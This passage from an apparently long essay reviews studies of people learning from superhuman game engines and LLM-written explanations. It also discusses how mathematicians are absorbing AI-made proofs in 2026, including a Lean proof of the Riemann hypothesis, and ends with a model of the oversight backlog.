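Without a control group, we can't tell how much of this came from learning the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to distrust the obvious move after seeing AlphaZero avoid it in a dozen solutions. Showing other players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested this. The researchers made that comparison only with their machine pupils, which learned much less from unrelated positions.

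Counting AlphaZero's move as the right answer also makes the scores hard to interpret. AlphaZero's move is usually very good, but another may be nearly as good. This scoring could have missed some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one.

One lesson, on valuing space and active pieces above material, seems to have failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a new puzzle because the opponent could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook would end up badly placed. The researchers suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

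The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is slightly more cautious, saying that the results "suggest an improvement". It is still encouraging that such a simple lesson might have worked. The players received no explanation in words, couldn't ask questions and had limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejects them. The theory of machine teaching also supports this kind of interaction.

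### Explanations that have to beat self-study

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three levels of machine learning. A weak system improves as it gets more data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system's explanations also make people measurably better at the task than a control group that studies the examples without them.

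Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the benefit of an explanation as

E = τ_ex − τ_h,

where τ_ex is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation and τ_h is the average score of people who studied only examples. Both groups have to solve new problems without looking back at the material. If the first group scores 60% and the second 50%, the benefit is 10 percentage points. It can also be negative. Earlier experiments had found that an explanation does harm when following it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided.

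Some machines had already met Michie's standard, for example by teaching people a winning strategy for a disguised version of noughts and crosses. But experts had to write new templates for every subject to turn the machine's rules into English. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs could do this work instead.

Their task was to find a faulty component, called a gate, in an electrical circuit with a light bulb. The learner connects extra power at some point in the circuit. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point, and otherwise it lies after it. A good test divides the possible faults evenly. If a test puts a fraction p of them in one group, the information it is expected to provide is

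H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test that splits eight suspect gates evenly provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits.

A learning program worked out this strategy from example circuits and expressed it as code. Two coding LLMs described what each part did, and a reasoning model turned their descriptions into explanations for beginners. Three LLMs then rated the explanations, and the researchers checked the highest-rated ones for errors before choosing which to use.

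Of the 144 people in the trial, 40 studied by themselves, 62 read the AI-written explanations and 42 read short explanations by an expert. Everyone practised on circuits with feedback on their answers, and was then tested on circuits, on blocked water pipes and on searching for a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works well on all three tasks. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on any of them.

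The expert's explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read the expert's version scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who studied by themselves, and higher than those who read the AI's version. The AI's explanations gave even these stronger learners no detectable advantage. But this comparison was exploratory and divided people by their performance on a single problem. The benefits on the other two tasks appeared only in still smaller groups, such as people who had read slowly. Some of these differences could easily be chance.

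### Why the AI judges got it wrong

The expert explained how to choose a test in 38 words, telling the learner to work out the sizes of the two groups that each test would produce, then pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The AI's version ran to well over 200 words. It introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explained how to use them in five steps. It contains everything important, but a beginner has to learn four new names to find it.

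For two earlier teaching tasks, the LLM judges rated the new AI-written explanations above the hand-written ones, even though the hand-written ones had taught people. Ai and colleagues had asked the judges to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, among other things, and the judges did not penalise the AI-written explanations for being more complex. The judges could also miss mistakes. They gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 to one explanation that assumed the circuit was a single path, which is wrong when the circuit branches.

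The evidence for a mismatch between ratings and learning is slightly indirect, because the judges used the expert's short explanations as model answers and did not rate them against the AI's. Even so, high ratings did not guarantee that people would learn. This is a serious problem for developers who want to train AI teachers using scores from other AI systems, because the training could produce longer and more impressive explanations that don't help anyone.

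The trial is weaker evidence about whether LLMs can explain things well, because the main explainers were DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, and newer models may be better at keeping things short. People also already knew the strategy, repeated halving, which is why an expert could write a better explanation. If only a machine had worked something out, no such expert would exist, and the developer might have to rely on the judges' scores alone.

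### Putting an engine's plan into words

A chess engine such as Stockfish can show its plan as a tree, with a branch for each reply the opponent might make. The tree is precise but hard to read. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in 2026 that people could still disagree with engines but had "lost the ability to explain why". In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had LLMs turn these trees into short descriptions, then measured how well other players did using the descriptions.

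They used 100 puzzles and gave each player the raw tree, a written description, a list of relevant concepts such as "fork" or "king safety", or no help. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the position that the player reached. For each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried up to three replies and continued with the one that the player handled worst, so a description that covered only the likeliest reply could do badly. These are the results for two LLM players, with descriptions written by OpenAI's o3:

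| Help for the player | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Written description | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Description revised after self-criticism | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Engine plays instead | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The first draft of the description preserved about five-sixths of the raw tree's benefit for o3, and the revised one preserved all of it. So an engine's plan can be put into words with very little loss. The missing detail was mostly about less likely replies. As the researchers added replies to the tree, the descriptions grew more slowly than the tree and sometimes left branches out. How well revision worked depended on the writer's knowledge of chess. When the weaker gpt-oss-120b revised its own descriptions, it added confident but incorrect analysis, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

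Naming the concepts did not help o3 at all. A player who knows that a puzzle involves a fork still has to find which piece should attack which others, and how to respond if the opponent avoids it. LLMs asked to write descriptions from the concepts alone had to guess the moves. In one puzzle, both models recommended capturing with the queen, although only the king could legally capture. In oversight, too, a correct label such as "symmetry argument" could make someone feel they understand a proof without enabling them to follow it.

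Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on puzzles from a children's book about chess tactics. The students had the book's solutions for some puzzles, descriptions by o3 for others, and no help for the rest.

| Help for the student | Likeliest reply only | Replies the student handled worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Human-written solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| AI-written description | 0.604 | 0.513 |
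| Best possible | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped. The AI's descriptions helped slightly more on the most likely line of play, and the book's solutions slightly more when opponents tried something else, but with 30 students, differences this small could well be due to chance. The book's solutions tended to give only the key idea, such as briefly giving up the queen to win it back with a knight fork. The AI's descriptions listed the moves one by one and sometimes misdescribed the board, in one case calling a knight a pawn.

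However, the students could see the text throughout each puzzle, so they may have followed instructions without learning anything. Unlike the school trial with GPT-4, this study did not test them on new problems after taking the help away.

### Ideas that carry over to the next position

A person who has learned an idea from a chess explanation can use it in positions that the explanation doesn't mention. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether AI explanations contain ideas that can be reused in this way. They showed an LLM four positions that could arise after a good move and four that could arise after a worse one. The LLM had to propose a rule that was true only of the good positions, and a computer checked the rule on 24 positions that the LLM had not seen. Eight of these were good, eight followed from the worse move, and eight looked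 like the good ones but contained a later mistake. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups, so a rule that was true of every position would score zero.

Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. Both models mostly picked out accidental details. One of Fable's rules was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the good examples but didn't explain why they were good.

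The models did better when their ideas were tested first. They proposed general rules, and a program checked these against 200,000 positions and kept the ones that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. With rules chosen from this list, Fable scored 29.6% and Sol 20.5%. The models could therefore produce more general ideas when something checked them, as we would expect if feedback matters more than a missing faculty. But the scores are still low, and the method needs a reliable way to tell winning positions from losing ones.

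Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled chess players to choose between explanations produced with and without the method. The players preferred the explanations produced with the method 59.9% of the time, but the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. They judged which explanation was better but did not try to learn from either, so the study can't show whether people learn more from the more general explanations.

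In all this work, one system found the move and another explained it. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, joined the two by connecting a chess network to a small language model. The combined model explains each move in words and plays at an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the website Lichess, so its explanations are at least based on strong play. But only other language models scored the explanations, for fluency and coherence, and the circuit trial showed that such scores may be a poor measure of learning.

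### Go players after AlphaGo

The strongest evidence that people can learn from a superhuman machine comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was not built to teach. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that its developers estimated a person would make one time in 10,000. David Silver, who led the project, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

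In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the quality of professional Go play from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each of 5.8 million moves with the best alternative. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

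Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

Shin and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the professionals improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players could still have memorised patterns for one corner of the board and used them in new games, which these tests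 could not distinguish from understanding. But even that would take skill, since knowing when a pattern fits is a large part of skill at Go.

The improvement seems to have come from studying with the programs, not just from seeing AlphaGo's games. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effects on elite players, describes research that found the quality of Go play was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years before levelling off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly over the same period, which makes it much more likely that the programs caused the change.

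These programs show which move they recommend and how likely each side is to win, but they don't adjust this to what the player knows, so they aren't teaching by the definition used here. The player does most of the work of learning, by trying a move, seeing the estimate fall and looking for the reason. This is like choosing one's own tests in the drug-dose example. Professionals can also explain what they have found to other players, who then don't have to repeat the work.

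Even so, people remain far behind. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version, reached 5,185. Under the standard rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Part of this gap exists because the machine can calculate more possibilities than any person can, which can't be taught. The rest may include ideas that people could learn but haven't yet, though nobody knows how much of the gap those ideas account for.

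### From board games to science

Like scientists, experts in Go and chess train for many years and inherit principles that took generations to develop. Machines have shown that some of those principles were wrong or incomplete, and the experts changed their minds within a few years. This is evidence that people can learn something important from a system that far surpasses them.

But Go players get feedback that scientists rarely have. A Go program can evaluate any move in seconds, so a player can test a half-formed idea hundreds of times in an evening. A biologist might need months of experiments to test one prediction from a new theory. A proof checker gives mathematicians quick feedback on whether a step is valid, but it doesn't estimate whether an approach is promising, as a Go program does.

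Lessons are also easier to write for games. Schut and colleagues could illustrate each concept with several positions, each with a definite recommended move. They relied on the grandmasters' ability to spot the pattern, and note that other fields may need new language to communicate what a machine has learned. A new scientific theory may introduce objects that nobody has heard of and have only one or two worked examples, so a specialist might have too few examples to infer the pattern.

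In one respect, an AI's scientific findings may be easier to teach than AlphaZero's ideas. AlphaZero had no language, so researchers had to extract its ideas from the network and guess what they meant. LLMs that do mathematics can already write about it and answer questions about a step that a reader doesn't follow, though it's unclear whether their answers lead to understanding.

The game studies are also a poor test of oversight, because they reward people for agreeing with the machine. Copying a stronger player's move usually helps someone win even if they don't understand the reason for it, but an overseer also has to notice when the machine is wrong. Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that programs like AlphaZero can be vulnerable to positions designed to mislead them. An experiment could include such positions among the puzzles and count how often the grandmasters rejected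 the machine's move for a good reason.

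## Whether people keep up with AI results in mathematics and science

People have kept up with some, but not all, of the AI-made mathematics of 2026. Specialists have understood two of the autumn's major proofs. The most famous proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, passed independent computer checks within a day of its release, but two weeks later mathematicians were still trying to understand why it works.

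Mathematics shows unusually clearly whether people keep up with AI results. In most sciences, a result that nobody understands may also be wrong, so when people are slow to accept it, it's hard to tell whether the explanation is bad or the evidence is weak. Once the proof checker Lean has verified a formal proof, there is little doubt that the proof is correct, so any remaining delay in accepting it is mostly a delay in understanding it.

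### How fast the results arrive

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI or people working with it had helped resolve so many that 32 of the top 100 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The new rate, 64 a year, can't last on a list of 100 problems, and a problem that papers mention often is not necessarily a deep one. But these weren't all lucky counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

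AI is solving less famous problems in bulk. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and said that it had fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

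For comparison, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the keeper of a well-known list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. The 111 include some that people had solved years earlier without anyone updating the list.

Checking AI results in mathematics takes people a long time when no formal proof exists. Johnson describes in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems on just ten research problems. At least one system passed on seven of the ten. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, so specialists would have to check the others by reading them. Grossman (2026) recounts in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI withdrew three of its papers and revised 14 more within a day. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on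 that scale as normal for new mathematics.

### Two proofs that people understood

One result that people absorbed quickly concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do substantially better. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map, for which the standard method takes about n³ steps. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that both assumptions are false.

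Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof and strengthened its results. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even if it had no overheads (n²/n^1.9992 ≈ 1.017), so hardly anyone will want to run it. Most of the result's value depends on people understanding it, because computer scientists want to know why the exponents could be lowered at all and whether the same idea can lower them further.

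Simplifying and strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than saying that one has followed it, because someone who can shorten an argument knows which parts are necessary. The two authors also met the practical test of understanding that Krenn and colleagues borrow from philosophy, since they could see consequences that were missing from the machine's version.

The other case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can help with problems that have no special structure. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate,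 and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar sequence for another well-known problem. An AI system solved it with a construction that specialists had missed. Outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, then checked and simplified the proof and explained how it fits with earlier work.

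In all these cases the readers were about as well prepared as anyone could be. Vassilevska Williams is a leading expert on problems like 3SUM, and Aaronson had been thinking about his conjecture for well over a decade. They already had the right concepts, knew what other people had tried, and could tell at once which step was new. An AI teacher can leave out a lot for such readers. We don't know how many hours the experts spent, or how long an ordinary graduate student would need to understand the same results.

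### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. It implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of related functions.

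Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the code is 17 million lines long, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge said that a written version would be an unreadable 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

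Checking the code was a routine job for a computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes doing this at the University of Waterloo. He had Lean compile all 175,187 files and list every assumption behind the final theorems, and it found only Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. Finally, a second, independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Neither kernel found an error. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that journals usually take months to check an important proof this far.

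Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter. Someone who reads one line a minute for 500 hours a year would need about 570 years to read the original and about two and a half to read the short version. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant to be more readable. It has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the short version, so line counts are only a crude guide to how hard a proof is to learn.

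### How much of it mathematicians have grasped

Mathematicians understand the outline. The proof constructs a certain volume V and traps it between two bounds. Very roughly,

V ≤ h − m × r + e₁

V ≥ h − e₂.

Here r measures how far the primes stray from their expected pattern, m is the number of times the proof repeats a construction called a theta lift, and e₁ and e₂ are errors that the proof keeps under control. The term h is enormous, and nobody knows its value. But if V is at least h − e₂ and at most h − m × r + e₁, then h cancels and

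m × r ≤ e₁ + e₂.

So r is at most (e₁ + e₂)/m. Using more repetitions divides the errors by a larger number but also increases the errors. The proof balances these effects by using about √x repetitions, which gives a bound tight enough to imply the Riemann hypothesis.

A reader can follow that subtraction in a minute and see why nobody needed to calculate h, but she doesn't learn why either bound is true, and proving them is nearly all the difficulty. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that links each part of the argument to the Lean code, divides the proof into 14 components. It places the difficulty in a single estimate and describes the other steps as well understood.

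The nearest thing to a readable account is a guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It was 164 pages long the day after the release and 265 pages a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader who wants to know why those hypotheses hold has to read the Lean code. The guide is a working draft, and Rubinstein lists what he still has to write up.

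*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done a lot to popularise Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge has said that he had not mastered all of the mathematics involved before he released the proof. But people are making progress. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) describes a talk on 1 December in which Thorne, a number theorist, explained the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge.

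It would also be odd to conclude after only two weeks that explanation has failed, when Claude and Alpöge took about six weeks to develop the Lean proof. Human proofs can take much longer to absorb. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil rushed out a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Brian Conrad, a specialist, had been studying it closely for months, and the original plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing it.

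The delay therefore has possible causes besides poor teaching. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said that the proof contains essentially all the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of it, so even an ideal teacher would have to give most specialists several advanced courses before reaching the new ideas. Grossman once asked a mathematician in an obscure field how many people in the world could understand her work, and she answered "Maybe 20 or 30". A proof that combines several such fields could well have no fully prepared readers.

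### What a checked proof leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the definition of "prime" in the file mistakenly includes every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, because every even number greater than 2 is 1 plus another odd number (8 = 7 + 1, for example), and Lean would accept the proof.

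For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read five theorem statements and the definitions behind them, rather than 17 million lines. Rubinstein published the statements with an explanation of why they mean what they should, and they match versions that the Lean community had written independently. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

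Mathematicians disagree about what is missing once the statement and the proof are both right. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, thinks that solving a problem only starts a longer process. Someone then has to verify the solution and write it up clearly, and other mathematicians have to absorb it and start using it in their own work. Finally, it enters the textbooks in its natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

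When proofs were scarce, mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of the field's overall progress, because solving a hard problem usually produced new techniques, trained students and eventually led to textbooks. AI can now solve problems without producing these other benefits. Tao predicts that proofs will arrive faster than people can verify them, that verified proofs will arrive faster than anyone can write them up, and that there will be too many published proofs to work into a settled theory. He warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain, and one appeared three months later.

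His own rule is that a proof "that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete". He says authors who can't give a clear expert-level talk on their result should not publish it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, similarly won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

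De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. They also concede that ordinary human proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, which readers fill in from what their community already knows. So whether or not we call it a proof, the Lean file records the steps far more completely than a human proof does, but is far less useful for explaining the argument to another mathematician.

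In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), an essay that Tao recommends, David Bessis argues that the intuitions people gain from proving a theorem matter more than the proof itself. He expects formal mathematics to split into a library that people can understand, like Mathlib (the main collection of mathematics in Lean), and a mass of results that are certainly true but that nobody has understood. He also complains that mathematicians get little reward for explaining an existing proof better.

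This last problem is older than AI. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares using AI in research to doping. But she blames her profession for having already turned itself into a race, with ever larger prizes for a few stars and too little thought about what the work was for.

The opposite view is that checking and understanding don't have to compete. Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2024) surveys the uses of proof software, and one obvious use is letting a confused reader look up the exact justification for any step. The atlas of the Riemann proof works this way. A certified result is also a safe starting point for someone looking for a better proof, because she knows the result can be proved. Sernau's group could cut the code so drastically because they could see at once in Lean if they had cut too much.

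People can also get much of a theorem's value without understanding its proof. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true, and those results became unconditional as soon as the proof passed its checks. But mathematicians can't yet apply the idea behind the proof to other problems. Tao adds that many practical applications become feasible only after people have fully digested a theory, and that AI systems learned mathematics from the digested version.

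Even a result that anyone can check may take work to understand. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a formula made of polynomials passes a certain test at every point, then another polynomial formula undoes it. To check a counterexample, you confirm that the formula passes the test and that two different inputs give the same output. A computer algebra program can do both very quickly, but these checks don't show how to find another counterexample. Tao wrote a post in July called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites.

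### Can AI speed up the explaining too?

Some signs are encouraging. Rubinstein had 164 pages about the Riemann proof the day after it appeared, more than any mathematician could have written about an unfamiliar proof in a day without help. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive website about the hypothesis, which was online eight days after the proof. Visitors can move a slider to see an infinite sum converge or diverge, and switch prime numbers on and off to see which whole numbers they generate.

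Six of the site's eight chapters lead up to the proof and cover mathematics that people have taught for generations. This fits what happens in schools, where AI tutors explain textbook material well. It's less clear that AI can explain its own new ideas. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide got stuck exactly where the new mathematics begins, although that was after two days of work.

Tao finds AI's mathematical writing fluent, but says it tends to dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the new steps. Alpöge joked that Claude's huge written account opened its first theorem by observing that a number that isn't ½ must be either more or less than ½. Tao also worries about writing that is too smooth. When a person struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn to slow down there. An AI can remove these signs without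 making the step any easier. Tao himself learned a great deal from struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers.

A developer could probably reduce these faults. For example, the model could mark the steps where its own search failed most often, which would restore some of the warning signs. AI exposition is already good enough for some purposes. The experts at the Harvard meeting graded the answers for clarity as well as correctness, and at least one system produced an acceptable write-up for seven of the ten problems. However, the mathematicians who contributed the problems already knew how to solve them, so they were not trying to learn from the answers.

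*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests using LLMs to fill in the steps that papers often skip with phrases like "by standard arguments", a task that suits AI well. A reader could ask for a missing step and get one version in ordinary language and another that a computer can check. This would give each reader only the detail she lacks, as a good tutor does. The checkable version would also protect her from a confident wrong answer, at least on points of logic.

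None of this shows that people learn new mathematics faster. Nobody has given one of two groups of number theorists an AI guide to a new proof and then tested both groups. The circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues gives reason for caution, because AI judges rated long AI-written explanations highly even though the explanations didn't help people. In the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says he expects AI's mathematical abilities to stay uneven. If he is right, explanation could be one of the abilities that lag.

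### Carter's stranded discoveries

Carter thinks the rest of science faces a similar problem, which he calls the legibility problem. A theorem is finished once somebody proves it, but a discovery in biology is useless until laboratories, clinics and regulators turn it into a treatment. He fears that many AI discoveries will go unused because there will be too much output for human institutions to sort through or put into practice.

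Keeping up could be even harder in science than in mathematics, for two reasons. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so nobody can check a result by computer without understanding it. Scientific revolutions also change the concepts people think with, as when germ theory replaced older ideas about disease. Such changes used to take a generation or more, but Carter suggests that AI systems could compress them into months, especially if AI scientists start to work mainly with one another and develop their own ways of describing things. By contrast, even if Alpöge's proof is impossibly long, its final theorem is about a function that mathematicians have studied since the 18th century.

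A drug can be deployed before anyone fully understands it, as Carter's own example of metformin shows, so he overstates the problem when he writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". He replies that metformin emerged from a long chain of human experiments, but experiments could also test a drug that an AI proposed for reasons nobody could follow.

A clinical trial takes years, so people can run only a few. If an AI proposes 10,000 drugs, someone has to choose which ones to test, and anyone who doesn't understand the reasons behind the proposals would have to rely on the AI's ranking. It matters most at this point that people can understand the proposals, because someone who knows even the general idea behind each one can throw out those that repeat a known failure.

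The number of discoveries may also exaggerate how much there is to absorb. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at software security, where AI has helped people find many more flaws. Records of known flaws have grown much faster than records of flaws that attackers have exploited, and growth has generally been slower for the more severe kinds. Attackers may not have caught up yet. But if many of the extra discoveries are minor, overseers can ignore those, provided they have a reliable way to identify them. The same analysis notes that submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in under a year, and that nobody has a good way to measure the value of the additional papers.

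Carter proposes shared databases where people can question AI findings, and a "translation layer" of systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. He doesn't want to slow AI science down, so his plan works only if AI can teach people what it discovers. His evidence is mostly analogies with chess, the history of science and fiction, and he gives no example of an important AI discovery that has already been stranded.

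### A model of the backlog

A little arithmetic shows what would have to be true for people to keep up. All the numbers here are illustrative. Let N be the number of important results per year, h the hours that a qualified person needs to learn one, P the number of overseers and H the hours that each can spend on learning per year. If the results are independent and one overseer learns each, people keep up when

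N × h ≤ P × H.

Suppose AI produces 50 results a year and each takes 400 hours to learn, or about ten weeks of full-time work. Learning all of them would take 20,000 hours. Thirty overseers with 500 hours each per year have only 15,000, so they can learn 37 or 38 of the results and fall 12 or 13 further behind every year.

| Results a year | Hours to learn each | Hours needed | Hours available | Results left over each year |
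|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 15,000 | None |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 425 |

If better teaching halves the time each result takes, the overseers have 5,000 hours a year to spare. A year's backlog of 12.5 results now takes 2,500 hours, so they can clear it in six months. If AI then produces ten times as many results, a far larger backlog builds up. Teaching would have to improve by about another factor of seven, to 30 hours per result, just to keep up.

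The model's assumption that one person per result is enough is optimistic. If three people had to learn each result to catch one another's mistakes, the 50 results would take 30,000 hours even with the learning time per person halved, and the backlog would return without discovery speeding up.

The arithmetic changes completely if each result builds on the one before. An overseer who wants to understand the fiftieth result then has to learn the other 49 first. At 200 hours each, that is 10,000 hours, or 20 years at 500 hours a year. At the original 400 hours it would be 40 years. Hiring more overseers doesn't help, because they would all have to go through the same sequence. To follow a chain of 50 results within a year, a person would have to learn each one in

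H / N = 500 / 50 = 10 hours.

So halving the cost is enough when results are independent, but a chain requires a 40-fold improvement.

Machines can start on the next result before people have understood the last one, and chains of this sort do seem to be forming. The next step beyond the generalised Riemann hypothesis is a broader version called the extended Riemann hypothesis. Cook (2026) reported progress on it in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* by 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement.

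But a chain is rarely as rigid as it is in the model. People can divide it up, so that each person learns one link and takes the earlier results as given. Rubinstein's guide allows this, because a different specialist could take on each of its thirteen hypotheses. Mathematicians have long worked this way on very long proofs. The drawback is that no single person then understands the whole argument, which may or may not matter for oversight.

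Simplification also shortens the chain of results that people have to learn. Students learn calculus in a year or two without retracing how Newton and his successors developed it, because later mathematicians reorganised the subject. If someone can turn 50 results into one coherent theory, an overseer might learn it in 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. Building such a theory is the last stage in Tao's process, and the one he thinks AI can speed up least. AI shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of 200 in five days, which suggests that it can at least help with the preparation, although a shorter proof is not yet a better theory.

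### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Researchers have carefully measured only N. The 32 famous problems in six months are equivalent to 64 a year, so 50 important results a year is a reasonable figure for mathematics, and OpenAI's October release shows how quickly that could become several hundred. Even this count depends on whose list of problems one uses and how much a partial solution counts.

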